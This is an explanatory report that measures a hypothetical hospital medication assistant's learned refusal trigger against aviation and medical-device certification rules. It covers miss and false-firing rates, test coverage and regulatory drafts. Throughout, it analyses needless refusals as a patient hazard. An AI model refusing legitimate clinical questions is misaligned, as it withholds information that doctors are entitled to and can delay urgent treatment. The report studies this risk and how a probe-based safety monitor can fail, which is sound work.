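Under paragraph 25.1309 of the rules for large aeroplanes, a failure condition with a worse effect must be less likely. Guidance from the European and US regulators gives these likelihoods as numbers. The standard ARP4754B links each grade of severity to a development assurance level, and DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, sets objectives for each level.

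| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Assurance level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major | Injuries, or much more work for the crew | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly more work, some discomfort | 10⁻³ (reference value) | D | 26 |
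| No safety effect | None | No limit | E | 0 |

The limit of one in a billion comes from simple arithmetic. Past records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with aircraft systems causing about a tenth of them. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the tenth among them:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The hospital group that receives 100,000 questions a day, 10 of them dangerous, could set its targets in a similar way. Suppose it has 1,000 wards and treats an hour on one ward like a flight hour of one aircraft. Dangerous questions then arrive at a rate of

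10 / (1,000 × 24) ≈ 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ per ward-hour

Suppose also that the language model would answer all of them harmfully, and that doctors and pharmacists catch nine in ten of the harmful answers. To stay within the limit for a hazardous failure, the trigger's miss rate m must satisfy

4.2 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 × m ≤ 10⁻⁷

so m can be at most about 0.24%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 1,250 dangerous requests, all caught. If the developers used all 40 of theirs as test cases and the trigger caught every one, they could rule out only miss rates above 7.2%, which is 30 times too high.

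For false firings, the allowed rate and the amount of testing depend heavily on how severely a needless refusal is graded. Each ward sends about 4.2 harmless requests an hour. If a needless refusal is graded minor, the false positive rate can be as high as 0.024%, and the developers could show that the trigger meets this limit with about 12,500 harmless requests and no false firings. If it is graded major, the limit falls to 0.00024% and they need about 1.25 million. The choice of unit also matters, because the rate per ward is a thousand times lower than the rate for the whole group.

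### Why software gets a level and no probability

Engineers can use service records to estimate how often a pump or a sensor fails. Software doesn't wear out, but a programming error is there from the start and produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions recur. Butler and Finelli showed that measuring very low rates of such failures by testing is impractical. DO-178C therefore requires developers to meet objectives for planning, requirements, reviews and tests, rather than calculate a failure probability. Higher assurance levels require more objectives and more independent checking.

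A trained detector doesn't fit this arrangement, because it makes errors at a measurable rate even when its code is correct. In its concept paper, EASA asks for both kinds of evidence. The detector gets an assurance level, and where the safety assessment uses numbers, the developers must also turn the detector's measured performance into a conservative estimate of the probability of each type of failure. EASA acknowledges that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is still difficult, and that the measured errors are averages.

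EASA does not yet accept learned components at levels A and B, or at the equivalent levels for air traffic control. A trigger with a hazardous failure condition would normally need level B, so EASA would not currently accept it. In conventional design, ARP4754B lets developers lower the levels when two independent parts would both have to fail, so two level B parts can guard against a catastrophic failure. EASA does not allow this reduction for items inside a learned component.

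### Where tracing stops

Under DO-178C, developers break each requirement down into more detailed requirements and then into code, and record the links between these levels in both directions. They write tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code the tests run. If some code doesn't run during the tests, either a requirement is missing or the code shouldn't be there.

The medication assistant's detector passes this check almost at once. Its central decision is one line:

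r · h > τ

One request above the threshold and one below it exercise that line and both of its outcomes. But the detector's behaviour also depends on the 4,096 numbers in r, and nobody can trace an individual number to a requirement. Luettig and colleagues conclude that the current standards don't directly apply to machine learning, because the data specify the behaviour, the models are uncertain, and engineers can verify little by inspecting their internals. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) also traces the problem to specifying behaviour through data instead of requirements.

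EASA's approach is learning assurance. Engineers usually draw development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA adds a second V for the data and the training, which makes a W. Developers must show that the data match the requirements and that the training process is sound, but they don't trace individual weights. According to a blog summary, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the newest draft of the concept paper calls the written description of operating conditions a "proxy" for traceability. Developers can tell whether an output arose under conditions they had declared and tested, even though they can't identify the rule that produced it.

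### EASA's objectives and the 40 examples

The current edition of the concept paper, Issue 02, dates from 2024 and contains numbered objectives. Before applying them, the medication assistant's developers have to decide what counts as part of the detector. They fitted r themselves, but another company trained the language model that produces the activations.

EASA has objectives for such off-the-shelf models, and the 40 examples don't help meet any of them. Developers must analyse whether the model suits their purpose, account for its documented operating conditions, and prepare their own test data. They may rely on the supplier's documentation for some facts about the model's training, but they must fill any gaps themselves. They must also deactivate functions they don't use, and it is hard to see how anyone could reduce a general language model to the functions that a dosing detector needs.

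**The operational design domain (DA-03).** Developers must define the conditions under which the detector should work, as a set of parameters with ranges, and experts must review them. Having few examples hardly matters here because pharmacists can describe the domain without any. They might list 8 ward types, 5 age bands, 3 languages, 4 length ranges, 3 user types, 20 drug classes and 5 routes of administration, such as oral and intravenous.

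The difficulty comes when the developers have to test across this domain. The seven parameters give

8 × 5 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 20 × 5 = 144,000

combinations, and 40 dangerous requests can fall into at most 40 of them. For measuring performance, EASA also describes a milder check, coverage of all pairs of parameters. If that means every combination of two values, drug class and ward type alone call for 20 × 8 = 160 dangerous requests.

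**Data quality and independent test data (DA-04 and DM-07).** The developers must record where each example came from and how people labelled it, then check that the data are complete, representative and properly separated. This is easier with a small set, since two pharmacists could check all 40 labels in an afternoon and trace each request to its incident report.

But incident reports contain only the errors that somebody noticed, so the 40 requests probably don't represent all dangerous ones. Even a random sample of 40 could have large gaps. If 5% of dangerous requests concern newborns, a random sample of that size has a 13% chance of containing none.

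EASA also wants separate sets for training, validation and testing. In safety-related applications, no example in the test set may appear in the other two. The test data should ideally be real, with synthetic data where appropriate. The developers could split their requests into 20, 10 and 10, but they would have to keep requests from the same incident in the same set.

**Generalisation bounds (LM-04).** EASA wants a limit on how much worse the detector may do in service, and since 40 training examples give none, the developers have to rely on the test set. If the trigger catches all ten dangerous test requests, they can claim a miss rate below 26%. With the hospital group's figures, this allows up to

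4.2 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 × 0.26 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

harmful misses per ward-hour. That is about 100 times the limit for a hazardous failure, and slightly above the limit for a major one. When the margin is this wide, EASA suggests constraining the learning process further or changing the design of the system around the model.

**Stability (LM-11 and LM-12).** Small changes to the training data should produce much the same detector. The developers can test this by leaving out each of the 40 requests in turn, refitting, and comparing the detectors. If leaving out one request changes many decisions, the detector depends too much on that request.

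The finished detector must also be stable against small disturbances in its input, throughout the operational design domain. If a disturbance changes the activations by Δh, the score changes by r · Δh, which is never larger than ‖r‖‖Δh‖. The decision therefore cannot change as long as

‖Δh‖ < |r · h − τ| / ‖r‖

This proof is only about activations. A misspelt drug name might move the activations further than a dose change from 5 mg to 50 mg, although the detector should ignore the misspelling and may need to react to the dose change. The developers can misspell, abbreviate and reword each of their 40 requests and check whether the decisions stay the same. If they do, that shows stability only around those 40 requests, while LM-12 covers the whole domain.

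**Robustness (LM-13).** The developers must test unusual cases inside the domain, out-of-distribution cases, and adversarial cases that might make the detector fail. Pharmacists can write questions about newborns, new drugs or unusual units without waiting for incidents, and these tests can reveal serious faults, as Schwarz's matched pairs did. But passing them provides little evidence about how the detector will behave in conditions that nobody thought to test.

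EASA therefore also expects the system to detect inputs outside the domain and stay safe when they occur. It considers this monitoring fairly simple for inputs like tables, but possibly much harder for images and language.

### No learning in service

Issue 02 also requires developers to confirm that the system cannot learn while in use. EASA calls this online learning and will not accept it at this stage. The restriction matters for detectors trained on few examples, because developers who start with 40 will want to add new ones as they appear. If the medication assistant refitted its detector every night, last month's test results would no longer apply to the detector in use. Automatically resetting the threshold based on recent requests would probably raise the same objection, since it changes which requests the trigger stops. The developers can still collect new requests, refit the detector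 offline and test it as a new version.

When EASA released Proposed Issue 03 for comment in June 2026, it listed reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems as additions, but not online learning. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward, but developers can freeze the trained model before use, so including it doesn't imply that a system may keep learning in flight. Until EASA states otherwise, developers should assume that its refusal to accept online learning stands.

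### Can tests cover open-ended language?

EASA expects the test data to cover the whole operational design domain. Engineers can divide a range of altitudes into steps, but nobody can list every way of asking about a dose. The 144,000 combinations describe the circumstances of a question but not its wording. A critic could reasonably conclude that EASA's demand makes no sense for a language system.

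Coverage is difficult even when the inputs are numbers. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, tried to measure it for VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Its inputs are the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice. Dividing these into bins gives

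100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000

combinations. Stefani and colleagues held the other aircraft's vertical speed fixed and left out the previous advice, which reduced the number to 192,000. They then removed combinations that could not lead to a collision. With τ seconds left and a vertical speed of at most 3,200 feet per minute, a dangerous approach is possible only if the difference in altitude is no more than

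h(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet

This is 633 feet with ten seconds left. They also removed cases in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically, leaving 76,416 combinations. About 1.97 million recorded states from earlier work covered only 2,001 of these, or 2.62%. Those recordings weren't designed for coverage, but the result shows how few combinations a large dataset can cover.

The method replaces a vague demand with a finite list of missing combinations. A program prints the list, and engineers can create scenarios to cover each combination. The hospital could likewise remove impossible combinations, such as adult patients on a neonatal ward.

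However, a check that leaves out harmless combinations would miss a trigger's false firings, because those happen in harmless cases. If VerticalCAS advised a pilot to climb when the two aircraft were already moving apart, the error would fall outside the 76,416 combinations. A trigger's developers would have to keep such cases in the list. Most of the reduction comes from leaving out the previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical speed, and a full safety case would have to justify both omissions.

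Stefani and colleagues exclude categorical parameters with no natural order, which would include drug class and route. They count a combination as covered after one scenario, whether or not the system behaved correctly, so they regard coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety. Four months later, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) found no comprehensive process in the literature that meets EASA's demands for both representativeness and completeness.

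EASA has already faced the problem of open-ended inputs with cameras. Its concept paper acknowledges that nobody can codify every possible image background and suggests, among other things, a statistical check of whether a dataset comes from the right distribution. A hospital could apply such a check to wording and cover wards, ages and drugs explicitly. This would be reasonable evidence for a trigger with minor failure conditions, but it would not show that the wording is fully covered.

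The hospital could also narrow the input by having doctors enter the drug, dose, unit, route and patient's weight in a form. The developers could then cover the ranges systematically. Ordinary code could compare many doses with a limit, so the hospital might not need a learned detector for them. For free text, the critic's objection holds, and a developer who claims complete coverage is claiming only to have covered the listed parameters.

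### When someone else checks the output

The evidence a trigger needs also depends on how much people rely on it. Under EASA's September 2026 proposal, an AI tool used by an approved aviation organisation may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. DO-178C already treats software development tools in much the same way.

Verifying a trigger's output "fully" is demanding because not firing is also an output. If a pharmacist reviews every refusal before it takes effect, this checks for false firings, but nobody checks the questions on which the trigger did not fire. To verify those as well, pharmacists would have to review all 100,000 questions a day. At one minute each, that is about 1,667 hours, or 208 eight-hour shifts. A hospital with enough pharmacists to do this would hardly need the trigger, except perhaps to decide which questions to review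 first.

The check must also be independent. A pharmacist who sees the trigger's score before looking at the patient's chart may simply agree with it. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and wants the human role to be workable in normal and abnormal conditions. As built, the medication assistant gives its refusal without any check, so it would need qualification under this principle.

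### Rules still in draft

EASA's special condition *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) requires applicants to show compliance with each applicable objective in the first edition of the concept paper. It is linked to the rules for small aeroplanes and followed proposals to build neural networks into aircraft systems.

EASA proposed general specifications, known as NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. The second proposal, which will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, was still to come.

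EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this rulemaking, bases it on Issue 02, so the objectives in Issue 02 are a good guide to what developers will have to meet. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves generative AI for later. A probe fitted to labelled examples is supervised learning, but the language model it reads is generative, so the proposal may cover only part of the medication assistant's detector.

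Proposed Issue 03 might make some triggers easier to certify. According to mefby, it cautiously allows off-the-shelf language models but strictly limits how critical their task may be. It would also let a system shown to make operations safer overall qualify for an assurance level one step lower, unless failure would be catastrophic. Developers would want to use this provision because triggers are meant to improve safety, but they would first have to show that the harm a trigger prevents outweighs the harm from its false firings.

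Two industry groups, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, are jointly writing a standard for developing and certifying aviation AI. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. Luettig and colleagues report that it will initially cover supervised learning in less critical uses. In February 2026, Werner and colleagues expected it to be first published that year. They also note that EASA sets objectives but doesn't prescribe the tools or methods for meeting them.

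The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has taken a different route. It works with applicants on particular projects first and plans to write general guidance from that experience. Its 2024 roadmap favours this gradual approach and separates AI that developers fix before use from AI that goes on learning. With NASA, the FAA has also supported a framework of three "overarching properties" that developers can use to argue for new methods of compliance:

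- Intent: the specified behaviour is what people actually want.
- Correctness: the system behaves as specified under foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity: anything in the system that the specification doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

Innocuity is the hardest of these for a detector fitted to 40 examples. The detector may have learned to react to the word "urgent", a reaction nobody specified and one that can cause needless refusals in emergencies. The developers would have to find and remove such reactions, or limit what a refusal can do. The framework gives them more freedom in how to argue their case, but they would still lack the same evidence.

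The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) recommends that early projects use suitable training methods, such as supervised learning on large, high-quality datasets, keep the models fixed after training, and operate them within a defined operational design domain. The medication assistant could meet the last two conditions but not the first. The authority expects adaptive systems to pose significant certification challenges. It also says that AI, like other complex software, cannot feasibly be tested in all foreseeable conditions, and that testing cannot replace sound development.

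Its other main advice is to reduce how much depends on the AI, for instance by adding safety monitors built with traditional techniques that limit what the whole system can do. The medication assistant instead relies on a learned safety monitor, fitted to far fewer examples than the language model it is supposed to constrain.

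## What medical-device rules would require

Unlike aviation law, medical-device law may apply directly to the medication assistant, depending on what its makers say it is for.

### Intended use and device classes

A device's intended use is its maker's statement of what it does, for whom and in what setting. FDA can also infer the intended use from advertising and from the product's design, so printing "for information only" on a dose calculator doesn't exempt it from the law.

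The medication assistant's makers could describe the same software in three ways. If they say it "searches the hospital's drug handbook", it is probably not a device. If they say it "answers dosing questions about individual patients", it is a device unless it meets all four conditions of the exemption for decision support. If they say it "prevents overdoses by stopping dangerous requests", the trigger has a medical purpose of its own. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance, defines a function as a distinct purpose of a product, which may be only part of its intended use. Advertising the refusals as protection against overdoses probably makes the trigger a device function.

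The makers can reduce the evidence they need by limiting the intended use, for example to adult wards. They then don't have to show that the trigger works for newborns, but they must still consider what happens if a neonatal nurse uses the assistant anyway.

US law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, mostly need only general controls like registration and proper labelling. For most Class II devices, the maker files a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The maker of a Class III device needs premarket approval and must show with its own evidence that the device is safe and effective. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can enter Class I or II through a route called De Novo.

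According to FDA, an AI device can be substantially equivalent to a device without AI if both have the same intended use and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. For the medication assistant, the nearest comparison might be a dose calculator. But a calculator doesn't withhold its answer because a request resembles 40 earlier ones, and FDA could reasonably decide that this raises a different question of safety. The makers would then need De Novo classification, or premarket approval if FDA judged the risk high.

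### Hazard analysis for both errors

FDA recommends that submissions for AI devices of any class include a risk management file, and it points makers to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical-device risks. The standard defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Makers begin with the device's intended use and foreseeable misuse, and trace how each hazard could lead to harm.

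| | Miss | False firing |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The answer contains a tenfold dose | The answer contains no dose |
| Hazardous situation | A nurse prepares the tenfold dose | A doctor needs the dose during a cardiac arrest |
| Harm | Overdose, possibly fatal | Delayed treatment, possibly fatal |

To estimate how probable the harm is, the standard's annex multiplies two probabilities:

P = P₁ × P₂

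P₁ is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P₂ is the probability that it then leads to harm. Tests of the detector help estimate P₁ but give no information about P₂, which depends on what doctors, nurses and pharmacists do next.

Whether the trigger is worth having can depend on P₂. Under the assumptions used for the aviation targets, one harmful answer a day would get past the hospital group's staff if there were no trigger. If each one harms a patient, that is 365 cases a year. A trigger with 95% sensitivity reduces this to about 18. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it also refuses about 36,500 harmless questions a year. If one needless refusal in 1,000 harms a patient, that adds about 37 cases, for a total of about 55, and the trigger is still clearly worthwhile. If one in 100 does, it adds 365, for a total of about 383, and patients would be better off without the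 trigger.

ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk before they begin the analysis, rather than meet a fixed limit like aviation's one in a billion. An auditor or regulator can challenge those criteria. Manufacturers must also check whether each safety measure creates new hazards. This applies directly to the trigger, which is a safety measure that creates a hazard when it fires falsely.

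FDA quotes an older rule that makers should analyse hazards in both normal and fault conditions. A trigger can fire falsely in normal conditions, when the code works as written, so a list of possible malfunctions would omit false firings. FDA also wants makers to consider the risks of missing or unclear information. A refusal that doesn't tell the nurse why the assistant refused, or whom to call, creates such a risk.

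### Software classes

IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical-device software, sorts software by the worst harm it could contribute to. Makers must assume the software will fail, and may then consider protections outside it.

- Class A software cannot contribute to an unacceptable risk.
- Class B software could contribute to an injury that is not serious.
- Class C software could contribute to a serious injury or a death.

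Either of the trigger's errors, a miss or a false firing, could be fatal, which suggests Class C. A pharmacist who checks every order before the drug leaves the pharmacy is a safeguard outside the software, which might justify a lower class for misses. That check doesn't help a doctor left waiting for an answer by a false firing, so false firings could keep the software in Class C.

For Class C software under IEC 62304, developers must document a detailed design for every unit and verify the code against it. As with DO-178C, this requirement suits the code around the detector but not the detector's learned parameters. IEC 62304 sets no accuracy target, so the detector's measured error rates belong in the ISO 14971 risk analysis.

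The language model is also hard to fit under IEC 62304's rules for "software of unknown provenance", which is software that the maker didn't develop for the device or whose development records are inadequate. The maker must state what the device needs from such software and review any list of known faults that its supplier publishes. An ordinary database has such a list, but nobody can list the prompts that will make a language model produce a wrong dose or misleading activations.

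### FDA's draft on AI devices

The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, issued on 7 January 2025, covers the evidence manufacturers should submit, from training data to monitoring after sale. It is the agency's most detailed account of how to test a detector like this one.

FDA wants test data to be independent of the training data, for example by coming from completely different clinical sites, and hidden from the developers while they build the model. It considers a single site generally inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.

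The medication assistant's 40 dangerous requests all come from one hospital's incident reports, so under this recommendation the developers could use them to train the detector but hardly to test it. Suppose three other hospitals each send 10,000 questions a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is dangerous. The hospitals would send 100 dangerous requests in about a month, but the developers would have to read about a million questions to find them. They can't avoid this by reading only the questions their detector flags, because the sample would leave out every dangerous request the detector missed.

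FDA wants data from several sites because models learn features peculiar to one place. In its example, a model learns to associate melanoma with the ruler that dermatologists place beside a suspicious mole. If the test images contain the same rulers, the error stays hidden. The word "urgent" in the medication assistant's incident reports could have the same effect.

Makers need a reference standard to judge the trigger against. This is the best available evidence of the true condition of each case, and makers should describe how uncertain it is. For the assistant, several pharmacists could decide independently whether each request was dangerous. They should not see the trigger's decision first, and the makers should report how often the pharmacists disagreed.

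FDA asks developers to explain how they chose every threshold and to describe the model in enough detail that a competent practitioner could build an equivalent one. Both are easy for a difference-of-means detector. But FDA also asks developers to identify the data used to train any pre-trained model they use, and a company that licenses a language model may be unable to find out what that data was.

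In the appendix on performance validation, FDA recommends that makers fix the study protocol, sample size and statistical analysis before the study begins. They should also state in advance what result would count as failure, and should not adjust the model based on the test results. If the version they sell differs from the version they tested, they should assess the possible effects of the difference.

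**Confidence intervals.** FDA usually judges the main results by their two-sided 95% confidence intervals, and generally doesn't accept a conclusion based on the measured rate alone. If the makers promise a sensitivity above 90%, the lower end of the interval has to exceed 90%. A trigger that catches all 40 dangerous requests in a test meets that target, because the lower end is 91%. If it misses one, the lower end falls to 87% and the trigger fails. When the data contain several observations of one patient, the interval must also allow for the similarity between those observations.

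FDA wants a device to be compared with a clinician, another device or standard care on the same cases. The makers could test the hospital's existing dose limits on the same requests as the detector. If those fixed limits catch as many overdoses with fewer needless refusals, the learned detector has no advantage to justify its extra risks.

**Subgroups.** An overall false positive rate can hide differences between subgroups. If palliative care sends 2% of harmless questions and the trigger refuses 2% of those, this adds only 0.04 percentage points to the overall rate. To expose such differences, FDA asks for results by age, sex, race, ethnicity, clinical site and other factors relevant to the device. Each subgroup needs enough cases for a statistically firm conclusion only if the makers claim a particular performance for it. Otherwise FDA asks for a reasonable number of cases, so a neonatal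 sample could be small and inconclusive. The makers could describe that sample honestly, but it wouldn't support letting the trigger act alone on the neonatal unit.

FDA warns about quality checks that discard inputs before the model classifies them. The discarded cases may be the difficult ones, so a strict filter can make a device look more accurate than it is. A filter for out-of-distribution inputs can do the same for a trigger. Suppose testers send 200 dangerous requests, the filter sets 20 aside as unfamiliar, and the trigger catches 171 of the other 180. Its sensitivity appears to be 95%. FDA's suggested worst-case analysis counts all 20 as errors, which lowers the sensitivity to 85.5% (171 of 200). The makers can defend the higher figure only if they explain what happens to the requests the filter sets aside.

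For software that advises professionals, the FDA may want a comparison of how well they work with and without it. For software that acts more independently, the device's accuracy matters more. The medication assistant needs both kinds of evidence because its trigger acts without review, and whether a refusal harms anyone depends on how quickly the doctor finds the dose elsewhere.

All of this is still a draft, and guidance isn't binding even when final. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the American Medical Association had urged FDA to finish the draft, while another group objected that it encouraged but did not require monitoring after sale. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the final version as second priority, to be published if resources permitted. In October 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*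 (Taylor, 2026) reported that finalising it had become one of the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027.

### The defibrillator

The draft doesn't say how accurate a device must be. Doctors and engineers agreed on figures decades ago for one kind of trigger, the automated external defibrillator, which reads a patient's heart rhythm through two pads and decides whether to allow an electric shock. On most models a bystander then presses a button to deliver the shock, while fully automatic models deliver it themselves. The bystander usually can't read the rhythm, so they rely on the device's decision even when they press the button.

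An automatic external defibrillator that fails to shock when it should leaves the patient in a rhythm that kills within minutes, while an unnecessary shock can disturb a working rhythm. *Automatic External Defibrillators for Public Access Defibrillation* (Kerber, Becker and colleagues, 1997) sets out the American Heart Association's recommendations for testing how these devices decide whether to shock.

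| Heart rhythm | Correct decision | Minimum test recordings | Correct decisions required | Lower confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse ventricular fibrillation | Shock | 200 | over 90% | 87% |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia | Shock | 50 | over 75% | 67% |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | 100 | over 99% | 97% |
| Atrial fibrillation, heart block and similar | No shock | 30 | over 95% | 88% |
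| Asystole (no electrical activity) | No shock | 100 | over 95% | 92% |
| Fine ventricular fibrillation | Uncertain benefit | 25 | report only | none |
| Other ventricular tachycardia | Uncertain benefit | 25 | report only | none |

In ventricular fibrillation the heart quivers without pumping, and in ventricular tachycardia it beats dangerously fast. The first two rows give sensitivities, and the next three give specificities, the share of cases in which the device correctly withholds the shock. The recommendations also require at least 300 recordings of rhythms that need no shock, which brings the minimum total to 600. The confidence limits are one-sided, at 90%.

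IEC 60601-2-4, the international safety standard for defibrillators, requires sensitivity above 90% for ventricular fibrillation, sensitivity above 75% for ventricular tachycardia in devices designed to detect it, and specificity above 95%. These figures apply to recordings without interference, such as the movement caused by chest compressions. That is why the device tells people not to touch the patient while it analyses the rhythm.

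Kerber and colleagues set separate targets for different kinds of case, with stricter targets where a wrong shock would be least excusable, and they acknowledged that for some rhythms nobody knew the right decision. The medication assistant's makers could do the same for decimal errors, unit errors, palliative care and neonatal doses. But they have only 40 dangerous requests to cover every kind of overdose, while the defibrillator needs 50 recordings for rapid ventricular tachycardia alone.

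They could not copy the accuracy targets. If a quarter of the people connected to a defibrillator need a shock, a device with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity is right about 86% of the time when it advises one. With the same accuracy, only about 0.2% of the medication assistant's refusals in the hospital group would be right, because its trigger reads every question anyone asks and only 1 in 10,000 is dangerous. The defibrillator can tolerate a 5% false positive rate because its instructions restrict it to people who are unresponsive and not breathing normally, which does much to keep false firings rare.

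Unlike dosing questions, heart rhythms also fall into a short list of types that cardiologists recognise. Even with these advantages, defibrillators are Class III devices in the United States, and the FDA has required premarket approval for them since a 2015 order.

### The Epic sepsis model

Training on many examples doesn't guarantee that a model will work well either. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It trained the model, a form of logistic regression, on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. That is roughly 10,000 times the number of dangerous requests used to train the medication assistant's detector, although most of those patients didn't have sepsis.

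*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18%. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. Of the alerts, 12% were correct. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

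Part of the gap may arise because Wong and colleagues defined sepsis differently from the way Epic did for its figures. Epic objected that the study left out the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. That may be fair, but it implies that the model's accuracy elsewhere didn't transfer to a new hospital without local tuning.

Later studies found the same problem outside Michigan. In 2023 Lyons, Hofford and colleagues found AUCs ranging from 0.55, barely better than guessing, to 0.73 across nine hospitals in one network. Another study by Wong and colleagues tracked alerts at 24 hospitals as Covid-19 arrived in 2020. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%, although nobody had changed the model.

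Kamran and colleagues reported in 2024 that the model did little better than chance when they counted only scores from before doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. Some of its apparent accuracy came from using doctors' orders as inputs. The medication assistant's detector could similarly appear more accurate than it is if its training requests came from charts in which a pharmacist had already questioned the dose.

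Alerts from Epic's model led to faster treatment in a randomised trial in one emergency department, published by Tarabichi and colleagues in 2022. Patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours when doctors and pharmacists saw the alerts, compared with 3.0 hours when they didn't. A detector with many false alarms can be useful where people can act on a warning or ignore it, but the trial doesn't support letting the model start antibiotics by itself. Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it, which a hospital with only 40 examples can't do reliably.

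### FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

The medication assistant's answers come from a language model, and FDA is still deciding how to regulate such devices. On 18 August 2026, it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with questions for the public. The agency says the paper is neither guidance nor a proposed policy, so the makers can use it only as a sign of FDA's thinking.

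*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) grades risk along two axes. The first is what the software does, which has four levels: it gives information, directs someone towards an action, acts under a professional's supervision, or acts alone. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Lenz compares the two axes with ISO 14971, since less supervision makes harm more probable and the consequences determine its severity.

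Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes some of FDA's examples. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies with FDA submissions, so it has an interest in the outcome. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low on the grid, while advice on adjusting a patient's long-acting insulin is high, although both only provide information. Automatically prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below automatically starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction doesn't make it count as mere information.

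A refusal doesn't fit neatly on the first axis because it gives no information about the patient and starts no treatment, yet the trigger withholds an answer on its own. On the second axis, routine refusals and refusals in emergencies belong in different places, as they would in an aviation hazard assessment. The makers would do best to classify the two errors separately and plan their evidence for the more serious classification.

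FDA is considering an approach to testing before sale that is modelled on how doctors qualify, with standard examinations followed by supervised practice. The reason is that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for testing on a representative sample to be practical (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). EASA faces the same difficulty but still asks for coverage of the whole operational design domain.

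According to Innolitics, the proposed examinations have ten elements. One tests dose calculations based on weight or kidney function, unit conversions and the handling of implausible values. Another tests whether the device stays within its intended scope, and counts excessive refusal as a failure. This element would address Adiniaev and colleagues' criticism that audits ignored harmless questions that got no answer. "Clinical confirmation" follows the examinations and ranges from tests on past patient inputs to a prospective study.

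FDA would evaluate the finished device rather than the language model or any other part alone, so the trigger would be tested together with the model. Suppose the assistant gets 10 dangerous requests a day, and the model recognises 8 of them and warns the doctor without the trigger's help. The trigger's misses then matter only for the other two. If it misses 5% of dangerous requests and its misses are spread evenly, a harmful answer gets through about once in ten days. But a probe reads the activations of the same model, so it may fail on the requests that the model also misunderstands. In the worst case, all of its misses fall on those two, and a harmful answer gets through about every other day. Distinguishing these cases requires testing the finished assistant, because separate tests don't show whether the model and the trigger fail on the same requests.

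Device makers also depend on whoever supplies the language model. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law-firm alert, describes a possible remedy in which the supplier voluntarily gives FDA a file of confidential information about its model, and device makers could refer to that file with the supplier's permission. This could answer the draft guidance's questions about pre-training data, but suppliers have little incentive to take part.

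FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Of its proposals, this one matters most to a developer with few examples. Innolitics strongly favours it, arguing that a study before sale covers only one version of the model and one group of patients. Lenz notes that FDA has suggested such a trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. For the medication assistant, monitoring would detect needless refusals more easily than misses. Every refusal appears in the log, so the hospital would soon learn how many were needless. A miss looks like an ordinary answer, and the hospital may discover it only after a patient has been hurt.

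### Responses to the paper

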